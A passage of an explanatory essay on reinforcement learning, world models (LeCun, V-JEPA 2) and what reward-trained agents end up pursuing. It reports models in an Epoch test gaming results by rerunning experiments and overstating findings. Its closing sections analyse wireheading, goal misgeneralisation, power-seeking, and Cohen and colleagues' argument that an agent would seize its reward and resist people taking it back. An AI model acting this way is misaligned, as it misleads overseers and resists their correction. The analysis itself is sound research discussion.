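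Sharpening should also change little about how a model represents a problem internally. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for such changes in a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during RL. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 points, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of mistake, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same method could easily distinguish early versions of the model from late ones using activity at the final answer, but could barely do so using activity during the reasoning. So RL seems to have changed how this model gives its answers more than how it represents mistakes.

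Their behavioural results fit sharpening less well. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Pure sharpening would not raise pass@256, though the rise amounts to only three more problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta still take the high starting pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already there. The experiment is weak evidence about what RL can do at its best, because the model was small, RL changed it only a little, and the earliest version studied had already had 200 steps of RL.

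Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested sharpening as a method in its own right. They used RL on three small language models, either to concentrate the model on answers it already favoured or to reward it for correct answers. Concentrating on favoured answers brought limited gains and was unstable, while rewarding correct answers produced large and steady improvement. The model may already be able to produce the right answer, but the reward identifies which answer is right. If sharpening means only becoming more confident, it does not describe well what RL does.

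### Evidence that RL adds abilities

A fall in pass@256 might hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that RL usually gives a model only 8 or 16 attempts at each training problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can hardly raise pass@256. But that practice can narrow the range of methods the model tries, and the model may then fail on other problems it could solve before. In their experiment, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

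Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. During normal RL, a fair number of these became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. In a second experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

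A model can learn from a problem it always fails, but not with the usual algorithm. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the group, so if every attempt earns 0, none differs from the average and the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. The model became less likely to repeat those wrong answers, which left more probability for answers it had not tried.

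A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while a standard RL method lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On the three larger benchmarks, the new method roughly matched the pretrained model at 256 attempts and did much better at one attempt. These results show that the loss of breadth is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence of new abilities, and they all come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

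Cai and colleagues reported larger gains, but they used a stronger model as a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, had the teacher write solutions to about 20 of them, trained the model on those solutions and then applied RL. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. A few examples to imitate thus made the practice that followed more productive, which fits the argument for a head start better than the argument for reward alone.

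RL might also add more when training lasts longer. ProRL, a 2025 project, argued that it does, and Cai and colleagues list longer, carefully controlled RL among the more hopeful evidence. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might add more when the model has to act over many steps instead of writing one answer. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that learned by RL to search for information. Its best score from two attempts was higher than the model's best from 16 before RL, and it found answers to questions that the model had never answered before RL. But in many of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the pretrained model took the lead only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so *KARL* leaves open whether the same would happen with more than 16.

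### Where the gains appear

In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data, so a model that solves a new kind of problem after RL may have seen something similar before. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the data themselves. They pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that each took 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL and tested the models on longer problems, counting a solution as correct only if every step was right.

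| Length of test problem | Pretrained model | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | None, although pass@1 rises |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some | Rises after RL on problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none | Rises after RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations |

The gains reached 42% when the RL problems were just beyond what the model had seen in pretraining, and disappeared when the problems were much too hard. The last row of the table is the best evidence in this debate that RL can add an ability, because the models learned to solve problems longer than any in their pretraining or RL data.

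Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the model had seen of a particular context, such as problems about teachers and schools instead of animals and zoos. During pretraining, they gave it only the simplest problems in the new context, and then they applied RL to problems of every length. When those simple problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new context. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on the longest problems.

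Differences in the tasks tested account for much of the disagreement over whether RL produces new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested popular kinds of mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and RL mostly improves reliability on those tasks. Studies that found new abilities tended to use tasks just beyond what pretraining covers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar view.

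The distinction between new abilities and better reliability is also less clear for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the problem a "multiplicative barrier", because the chance of success falls with every extra step. Suppose the robot gets each of the soufflé's 30 choices right 70% of the time. Its chance of producing at least one good soufflé in 256 attempts is about 0.6%. If practice on easier recipes raises its accuracy to 90% per choice, success within 256 attempts is almost certain. The robot has only become more reliable at choices it could already make, but in practice it has gained the ability to cook a soufflé.

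Two further experiments suggest what sets the limit. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models learned a new action only after it had succeeded in a certain number of groups of attempts. The researchers could calculate this number before training, and it held for several model sizes and versions of the algorithm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that better feedback can make up for rare success. A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the desired behaviour only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding complete success did not teach it the behaviour, but rewarding each partial step raised the rate to nearly 50%. The limit depends on the reward as well as on the pretrained model, but choosing which steps to reward also took human knowledge.

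### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Even if RL can only build on what pretraining provides, a system that starts with human text may still discover things that no person knew. In May 2026, an OpenAI model did so in geometry. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement anyone knew, a rescaled grid, gives about:

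n^(1 + C/log log n)

Here C is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) describes how the model disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, it found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but, unlike the old fraction, doesn't shrink as n grows.

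According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the human role was to run the model and check its proof. The model was general-purpose rather than built for mathematics, and OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Its proof replaces the number system used in Erdős's construction with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had connected with this problem.

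This counts strongly against the claim that AI trained on human data can't go beyond human knowledge. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so a system that only predicted their opinions would have agreed with them. A weaker claim survives, that human text limits the ideas a model works with but not the conclusions it can reach. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The tools already existed, although nobody had used them on this problem. But human mathematicians also work mostly with tools they learned from others, so Bubeck's remark distinguishes the model from them less than it may seem to. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI can work in difficult territory for longer than people can without being overwhelmed.

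Models have done worse at inventing ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

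On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for how much slower its method was, and even that gain seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance, which is a form of reward hacking. They also overstated their findings in their reports.

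The models fell back on known techniques when they needed a new one, which may reflect a ceiling set by human data. But Epoch's other results suggest that at least part of the problem was carrying out an idea, since two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data and still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also separates ideas from execution. In its two case studies, agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

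Feedback may explain some of the difference between mathematics and AI research. A proof is either right or wrong, and a model can check each step as it goes. To find out how well a training method works, a model has to run an expensive experiment, and the result varies from run to run. Go and medicine differ in the same way in the argument about grounded rewards, and the difference would exist whatever data a model started with.

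All the models had both pretraining and RL, so neither the unit distance disproof nor Epoch's test shows how much each contributed. In the disproof, the number theory presumably came from human text. The persistence to follow a long argument to its end may have come from RL, or RL may only have made it more common. In Epoch's test, the models may have failed because they lacked examples of how people invent methods, since papers describe the finished idea and leave out most of the failed attempts. Or they may have lacked practice at research that takes weeks.

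To measure how much pretraining and RL each contributed, researchers would need to give OpenAI's model the same problem before and after RL, with the same number of attempts. If the pretrained model found the proof once in a thousand attempts, RL would have made an existing ability more reliable. If it never found the proof, the result would be harder to interpret, because researchers couldn't tell whether its chance of success was zero or one in a billion. They would also need to vary the pretraining data, as Zhang and colleagues did. That is feasible for a 100-million-parameter model that does arithmetic, but for a model capable of new mathematics it would mean repeating the most expensive part of training several times.

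## The argument that world models must come first

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks an AI should learn by watching the world before it learns to imitate text or maximise reward. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while engineers put self-driving systems through millions of simulated trials. He answers that the teenager already has a world model, so she can predict, without trying it, that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast.

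Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. LeCun uses it to mean a model that predicts only the aspects of future states that matter for the task.

### Watching before acting

LeCun holds that people and animals get most of their knowledge by observation. Before they can walk, babies learn that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall. He hypothesises that a machine could learn such things from video by learning to predict. To predict how a scene will look from slightly further left, it would have to represent how far away things are. Representing depth would make it easier to pick out separate objects, and then to learn that an object passing behind another will come out again. LeCun also favours starting with observation because trials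 in the real world are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

LeCun also thinks that reward contains too little information to teach an agent about the world. In his lecture slides, he writes that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials" (LeCun, 2024). Ord made a similar point about language models, and Sutton answered that an agent should learn from everything it observes. LeCun accepts that reinforcement learning with a learned world model could need far fewer trials. But he argues that if the model learns by predicting observations, prediction trains most of the system and reward has only a minor role.

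LeCun is no more hopeful about language models, which he called a dead end at the RAISE conference in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In 2022 he argued against them partly on the grounds that giving such a model a new goal on the fly was essentially impossible, but developers now do this whenever they ask an agent to search the web or fix a program. He also argued that much common sense about the physical world appears in no text, and progress on written tasks doesn't address that objection.

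### How a JEPA learns from video

LeCun calls his proposed world model a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input such as an image. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team that included LeCun, trained a large JEPA called *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of internet video. It learns like this:

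1. The software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into an embedding.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip, including the hidden patches, into another embedding.
4. A predictor network receives the first embedding and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the part of the second embedding that describes them.
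5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

In symbols, training minimises this difference:

|P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, and Δ gives the positions of the hidden patches. E and Ē are the two encoders, and P is the predictor.

The encoders could produce the same numbers for every clip. Every prediction would then be right, but the embedding would be useless, a failure called *collapse*. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues set the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights instead of training it directly.

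A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on a tree, which is impossible and rarely useful. It also handles uncertainty badly. If a van is equally likely to turn left or right at a fork, and training penalises the squared error in each pixel, the best prediction is the average of the two futures, with a half-transparent van on each road. An embedding can leave out the leaves but should keep the van's direction. LeCun's 2022 design therefore gives the predictor an extra input for whatever the past doesn't determine, so that one value produces the left turn and another the right. V-JEPA 2's predictor makes only one prediction for each input, so it doesn't test this part of the design.

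According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a JEPA learns which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". It does learn which aspects are predictable, but the training formula doesn't measure their relevance to a goal. For example, a warning light that flashes at unpredictable moments might be the most important thing in a kitchen, but training does little to make the encoder represent it.

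### A built-in cost

A world model doesn't choose actions, so LeCun adds a cost module. It computes a single number from a state of the world, and the agent tries to keep this number low. One part, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed by design and never learns. In a robot, it might go up when the battery runs low or something strains an arm, and go down when the robot meets people or sees something new. The other part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, much as a value function predicts future rewards. The agent then plans as follows:

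1. It estimates the current state of the world.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The agent changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has a good plan.
6. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it with models they wrote by hand. Because planning is slow, LeCun would also train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices, so that the agent can eventually perform familiar skills without planning.

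A cost is a reward with a minus sign, but LeCun's robot can do more with its cost than most RL agents can do with their reward. Their environment computes the reward by a rule they don't know, so a robot has to touch a hot stove to learn that doing so earns −10. LeCun's robot contains the rule, so it can compute the cost of a state it has only imagined. The rule is also *differentiable*, meaning that the robot can calculate how a small change to each action would change the cost.

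This helps only if the world model predicts what the cost measures. Cooking videos show stoves but not the readings of a heat sensor in a robot's hand, so the robot would still have to learn from its own experience how the two are connected. Designers also have more to decide. LeCun's possible drives include curiosity, a liking for praise and discomfort at other people's pain, whereas the 2021 paper suggested that a reward of +1 for each pebble collected might be enough.

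### What V-JEPA 2 achieved on robots

Assran and colleagues tested the world model and the planning loop with a much simpler cost function. They kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current embedding, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next embedding. Each embedding contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000. Many of these are probably redundant, but each prediction still gives the network much more to learn from than one reward would.

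The planner chooses movements to minimise the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. In one test, it sampled 800 possible movements, then sampled again around the best ones, repeating this for ten rounds. The arm made the chosen movement and the planner started again.

The researchers ran the system on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitation, which they had also trained on recordings from the same kind of arm.

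| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box while holding it | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares its model, in one laboratory, with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning a single movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many options in each round. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that a robot can plan without predicting pixels.

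The researchers did some of the planning themselves, however. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. Without the first two, the system would have to plan further ahead, and prediction errors would accumulate while the number of possible action sequences grew exponentially. LeCun's full design leaves the choice of sub-goals to a module called the configurator, which he describes as the most mysterious part of the design. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

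The results show little about how V-JEPA 2 compares with RL, because neither of the other systems learned by RL. V-JEPA 2 needed no reward, but it did need data from people, who filmed most of the videos and steered the robot arm in the 62 hours of recordings.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to continue this programme at his own company, AMI Labs (for "Advanced Machine Intelligence"). He wants to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan long sequences of actions, according to Fortune (2025). The Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Its first partner, the health-technology company Nabla, is to get early access to its models.

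AMI has promised to publish research, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. But in September 2026, TechCrunch reported that AMI and other world-model developers were disclosing little, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May gave JEPA some support but also showed that current models are brittle. The robot results from LeCun's time at Meta are better evidence for his approach than AMI's funding or plans.

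### The reply from reinforcement learning

LeCun accepts Silver and colleagues' point that prediction alone cannot choose actions, so he gives his agent a cost. He writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run. Reversing the sign of the cost turns this into maximising a return, so his agent also maximises reward.

LeCun calls the drives internal and contrasts them with external rewards. But Sutton and Barto's account of reward includes rewards computed inside the robot, as long as the agent can't change them at will, and LeCun's intrinsic cost meets that condition.

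For decades, RL researchers have also built agents that learn world models. LeCun cites Dyna, which Sutton published in 1991, and Oak would learn a model of each of its options. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should train the model, and two well-known families of RL agents also differ on this.

MuZero turns a board or a screen into an internal state and predicts how each possible move would change that state. Training checks those predictions only against the reward, the value and the policy (the moves that MuZero's search selected). The internal state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the board.

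The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and his co-authors, learn a model that predicts rewards and also reconstructs what they observe. They then improve their policies by practising on sequences the model generates.

### What a model trained on reward can leave out

Suppose a kitchen robot earns a reward for clean dishes. The kitchen also has a fridge with a button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open.

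| Dishes | Fridge door | Best action for clean dishes | Best action for cold food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Open | Wash | Press the button |
| Dirty | Closed | Wash | Leave the button alone |
| Clean | Open | Rest | Press the button |
| Clean | Closed | Rest | Leave the button alone |

While the robot is rewarded only for the dishes, the fridge door has no effect on the reward, the value or the best action. A model like MuZero's can therefore treat the four combinations of dishes and door as two and still predict all three perfectly. Then the household asks the robot to keep the food cold. If the door is open half the time, a robot that can't represent the door will choose correctly only half the time, however carefully it plans. It has to learn about the door from new experience.

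A model like Dreamer's was trained to reconstruct the door in every image, so it already represents the door. If the robot has pressed the button before, the model may also predict what the button does. The robot only has to learn that the new reward is higher when the door is closed.

A world model can also benefit from leaving things out. If a television is flickering in the corner, a model like Dreamer's uses some of its capacity to redraw the flicker. MuZero's can leave it out because it doesn't affect the reward, and a JEPA can leave it out because it is unpredictable. But a JEPA would probably still represent the fridge door, because the door usually stays as it was a moment ago.

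This matters for Silver and Sutton's two-level reward, which changes with the user's feedback. A model trained only on the old reward may have discarded information that the new reward depends on. An assistant with adjustable goals therefore needs a model that covers more than its current reward, as LeCun would expect. But Dreamer, an RL agent, learns such a model without any human video.

### Why an agent with many goals must have a world model

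Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, however it was trained. The theorem assumes a simple environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.
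- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

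The idea of the proof is to give the agent bets disguised as goals. Suppose a dishwasher's start button works 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find this out by watching a robot that knows the kitchen. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and have it work more than r times
- turn right, then press the button ten times and have it work at most r times

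The robot can't influence the button, so it should choose the more likely result. When r is 6, the first result has a 65% chance and the robot turns left. When r is 7, the first result has only a 38% chance and the robot turns right. A perfect agent would switch between 6 and 7 only if the button worked between about 65% and 74% of the time, so the researcher has learned roughly how reliable the button is. More presses would narrow the range.

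She can repeat this for every state, action and result until she has a complete model of the environment. She needs to see only which actions the robot chooses for which goals, and nothing inside its network. If the true probability of a result is p, the error in her estimate is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, this limit on the model's error is 0.2 when goals have up to 11 sub-goals and about 0.06 when they have up to 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a fire has a probability of one in a thousand, the limit with 101 sub-goals is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so a very capable agent could still act as though fires never happen.

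Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and its choices don't reveal how likely that action is to work.

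Both sides can use the theorem. LeCun's supporters can argue that an agent that is good at enough goals can't avoid learning a world model, so developers may as well build one deliberately. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Defenders of reward can reply that the model doesn't have to come first, because if RL makes an agent good at enough goals, its policy will contain a model even if nobody trained one. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses this model to plan.

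However, the theorem assumes an agent with many goals, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis needs only one. The dishwashing robot can do its job perfectly without knowing anything about the fridge door, although a robot that can follow instructions about both must know about the door. The theorem therefore supports the hypothesis only if pursuing one reward makes an agent good at many other goals. Silver and colleagues expect this to happen in a rich environment, but the smaller goals a squirrel must achieve to get food don't necessarily include every other goal somebody might give it.

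The proof needs only a small set of well-chosen goals, not every possible goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, including language models, which Sutton says do not have world models. But it still doesn't show that one reward would lead an agent to acquire the necessary range of goals.

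### Free energy as a rival objective

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a different single objective. According to his *free-energy principle*, living things minimise a quantity called free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising their observations are under their own model of the world. An observation with probability p has a surprise of −ln p. A creature can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs, or by acting so that it observes what it expects.

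This theory treats goals as expectations. Suppose a robot's model gives a clean kitchen a probability of 0.9 and a dirty one 0.1. A clean kitchen then has a surprise of about 0.1 and a dirty one about 2.3, so the robot has a reason to clean. A reward that was 2.2 higher for a clean kitchen would give it the same reason. In simple cases like this, the principle is another way of writing down a reward, though it also gives the agent a reason to look for information. Friston's theory assumes that agents have world models, and Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as a justification for that assumption.

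### Where the two sides disagree

LeCun and Silver and colleagues propose similar objectives, although LeCun called his section on this subject "Reward is not enough". Both want an agent that optimises a single number over the long run, but they differ on where that number comes from. LeCun wants designers to build in a set of drives that the agent can evaluate in advance, whereas Silver and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, expect a simple reward from the environment to be enough.

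They disagree much more about the training method. LeCun wants an agent to watch video for a long time before it acts, and to learn mostly from its errors in predicting that video. Oak would also learn by prediction, but from its own actions right from the start. To compare the two methods, researchers could train one robot with V-JEPA 2's million hours of video and an identical one without it, then measure how many hours of practice each needs to learn the same household tasks.

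## What an agent trained on reward ends up pursuing

LeCun would choose his robot's drives carefully, whereas Silver and colleagues think that intelligence is often "orthogonal" to an agent's goal, meaning that many different rewards could lead to much the same abilities. If they are right, an agent that collects pebbles could become brilliant and still aim to collect pebbles, so an agent's intelligence is very weak evidence of whether its aims are good.

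The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar claim in 2012, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so a developer could accept it and still expect capable machines to turn out well in practice. The 2021 hypothesis is less comforting because it concerns what training would produce. If many different rewards would each make an agent capable, then training an agent until it is capable does nothing to select a good goal. The pebble collector might learn a lot about ethics because it has to persuade people to help, but it would use that knowledge to get pebbles.

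Bostrom also argued that many of the same means, which he called instrumental goals, are useful for very different final goals. An agent can usually achieve more if it stays in operation, keeps its goals unchanged, improves its technology and acquires resources. The pebble collector's vehicles, inventions and corporation are such resources, and other people may want them for other purposes.

*Power-seeking* is a more general version of this idea. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay on the theory of agents, defines it as moving towards states that offer the best average outcome across many possible reward functions. Suppose a robot must choose between a left door that leads to a pantry and a right door that leads to a hall with three more rooms. If its goal is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, the right door is the better choice three times out of four. Money and control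 of infrastructure are like the hall, because they keep many options open. But this calculation assumes that the agent acts optimally and that every goal is equally likely. Training guarantees neither, so the calculation gives a reason to expect power-seeking but not an estimate of how common it will be.

### Three robots with the same score

Suppose a household trains its kitchen robot by typing a score from 0 to 10 into a tablet every evening, which the robot receives as its reward. Suppose also that during training the worktops are always bare when the kitchen is clean. Training could then produce a robot that pursues cleanliness, the number, or bare worktops. All three robots would earn the same scores, so the household couldn't tell from the scores which one it had.

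| What the robot pursues | A birthday cake is on the worktop | The tablet is unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| A clean kitchen | Leaves the cake | Ignores the tablet |
| A high number | Leaves the cake, to avoid a bad rating | Types in 10 every evening |
| Bare worktops | Throws the cake away | Ignores the tablet |

The robot that throws the cake away shows *goal misgeneralisation*. It learned a goal that fitted every reward in training but differs from the intended goal in a new situation. The robot that types in its own ratings is *wireheading*, which means taking control of its own reward.

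*Reward hacking* is a broader term for scoring highly without doing what the designers meant. For example, a robot might hide dirty pans in the oven before the evening inspection. A robot that pursues reward would have a reason to do this, but a robot that knows nothing about reward might also have learned by trial and error to hide pans there. So reward hacking alone doesn't show that an agent is pursuing reward.

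### The argument that an agent would take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would behave like the robot that types in its own ratings. They reason that the agent has to work out what its reward represents. The household uses a high rating to mean that the kitchen is clean, but every high rating the robot has received also fits the theory that the number itself is what matters, and no observation can refute that theory.

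The rest of the argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent can think of explanations at least as well as a person can. A person could guess that the reward depends on the number in the tablet, so the robot will consider this too.
2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning sensibly. If it would gain by finding out which explanation is right, it will try to find out.
3. The agent has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
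4. A test is cheap. The robot could leave the kitchen dirty for one evening and type in a 10.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. This includes gaining lasting control of the tablet.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win. People who tried to take the tablet back would therefore fail.

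A calculation shows how the first four assumptions work together. Suppose the robot earns 6 points a day by cleaning, plans 1,000 days ahead, and assigns a 10% probability to the theory that only the number matters. If the theory is right, typing in 10 every day gains the robot 4 points a day, or 4,000 in total. If it is wrong, the robot loses 6 points on the day of the test. The expected gain is 0.1 × 4,000 − 0.9 × 6, or about 395 points. The test would be worthwhile even if the robot assigned the theory a probability of one in 600.

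A robot that cared about only one day's reward could gain 4 points or lose 6, so it would need to be more than 60% sure before trying. A robot that planned far ahead would need to be just as sure if the household would scrap it after a failed test, because it would risk all 6,000 points it could earn by cleaning. The argument therefore depends heavily on long-term planning and on safe opportunities to experiment.

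The robot's test would succeed, because its reward does come from the tablet. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a short account of the paper, gives an example of what might follow. An agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It then has a reason to get rid of anyone who might remove the photograph. It can also always use more energy to protect the camera from less and less likely threats, even a comet. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for the energy needed to grow food. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had described the same incentive as an incentive to gain arbitrary power.

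Whether the third assumption holds depends on what the agent knows about. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a computer and a memory cell, and Cohen accepts that such a program might never consider the more complex theory. A household robot has to understand tablets and people anyway, so it has much less reason to rule that theory out. The fifth assumption is the boldest, because it treats a lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to think an agent could do it.

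### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained agent optimises. Training uses reward to change the agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent will aim for reward. His argument is mainly about *policy-gradient* methods, a family of RL algorithms that developers often use on language models. In their simplest form, they change the agent's weights after an action like this:

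Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | h)

θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, G for the return, and π(a | h) for the probability the policy gave action a after history h. The return appears only as a multiplier, which determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. The policy can choose actions without predicting a reward.

Turner's account of what happens next would go like this for the kitchen robot:

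1. The robot washes a plate because the plate is dirty. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led it to do so.
2. After thousands of such rewards, the robot has strong tendencies that concern plates and pans, and none that concern tablets.
3. The robot later learns that the tablet controls its training. By now it judges plans by how clean the kitchen will be. Typing in 10s would train it to type instead of clean, so it leaves the tablet alone.

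People do something similar when they avoid a drug because they expect it to be so rewarding that they would become addicted. Turner also points to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproductive success without making it most people's main aim. Selecting agents for high reward also selects them for whatever reliably goes with it, so the selection alone doesn't show that they will pursue reward.

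This is a good argument against the idea that RL produces reward-seekers by definition, but it doesn't show that the resulting agents are safe. The reasoning in the third step applies equally to the robot that pursues bare worktops, which might take the tablet away to stop the household from training it to leave cakes alone.

Cohen has answered with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by noticing what raises its reward and doing more of it, so it is deliberately pursuing reward, whatever its deeper motive. He also thinks that people are poor evidence of what such an agent would pursue, because they have instincts they did not learn from reward.

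The video games are a strong example for agents that have to adapt to new rewards, as Silver and Sutton's assistants would. But trying to raise a score by playing well is different from trying to rewrite it. Cohen's argument that an agent would go from the first to the second depends on his assumptions that the agent takes rewriting the score seriously as a possibility and can test it without losing much reward.

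### Planners and trained habits

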